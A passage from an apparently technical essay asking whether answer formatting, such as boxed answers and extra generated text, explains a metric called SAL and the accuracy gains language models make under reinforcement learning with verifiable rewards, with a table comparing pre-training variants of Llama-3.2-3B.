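In the earlier example, a premise fires in all of a model's 100 solutions, with one conclusion in 95 of them and another in 28. The estimated probabilities of the two rules are 0.94 and 0.28. Suppose the first rule is strict, the second is noise, and the model continues after its answer to write and solve two more problems in the same way. If the three parts are independent, the noise conclusion will appear in about 63% of the texts, and its estimate will rise to 0.62. The strict rule's estimate will rise only to 0.99, so the gap between the two will shrink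 from 0.66 to 0.37.

The model has failed to stop generating text, but it distinguishes the two rules as well as before. This could be why Llama gave most rules a high probability whatever their label. Liu and colleagues found that Llama was less likely than Qwen to answer a bare question, so it may also have produced more of this extra text in the SAL study. Whether it did depends on the prompts and on where the researchers cut off each response.

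The control suggested earlier, running identical text through every model, would remove this difference. Researchers could mix solutions to new problems from all seven models and train each model's SAE on the same mixture. They would then calculate SAL for each model on each model's solutions, which gives 49 scores. If Qwen still scores higher than Llama on the same solutions, the difference comes from how the models process them, though it could still come from how they process layout.

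Researchers could test that last possibility by removing the dollar signs and stock phrases from each solution and putting the answer in plain words, while keeping every mathematical step. A score that measures soundness should hardly change, but one that depends on formatting should fall or rank the models differently.

### Where format is not the obstacle

Even if format affects SAL, it doesn't easily explain the final accuracies that SAL predicts. In Lyu's outputs for MATH500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the answers the tolerant program could read were in responses with a box, both before and after RLVR. The box-reading programs therefore missed few answers, and almost none of the gain came from format. For Qwen2.5-32B, format also accounted for only about 2% of the gain on multiple-choice tests (confidence interval −19% to 20%). This base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked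 to.

Some evidence points the other way. Lyu reports that Chang and colleagues trained their own models and found that, on familiar kinds of problem, most of the improvement in scores from a strict scoring program came from those scores catching up with a lenient program's. The share of improvement due to format seems to vary with the model, the prompt and the scoring program.

Format rewards also stop helping fairly soon, while other rewards can improve a model further. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded models for confidence in their answers and generally got better results than with a format reward. RLVR can teach the expected format within a few steps, so a base model that starts with the wrong format should lose little in the long run, unless its training collapses as Mistral's did.

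Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that is especially hard to explain by format. They applied the same reinforcement learning, with the same template, to three versions of the base model Llama-3.2-3B:

| Pre-training | Average before (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Plus mathematical text | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| Plus mathematical text, then questions joined to answers | 0.14 | 20.7 |

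All three versions had the same opportunity to learn the answer format, but their final scores differed widely. The additional mathematical text evidently helped, which supports the view that pre-training matters. The third version's low starting score may be due to the template, since the same template reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 0%.

These models would also be a good test of SAL, because the version with the best final result has the lowest accuracy before RLVR. If SAL ranked all three correctly, it would reflect something that this accuracy doesn't. But the comparison should include the base models' accuracy with a better prompt, which might be enough to correct the order.
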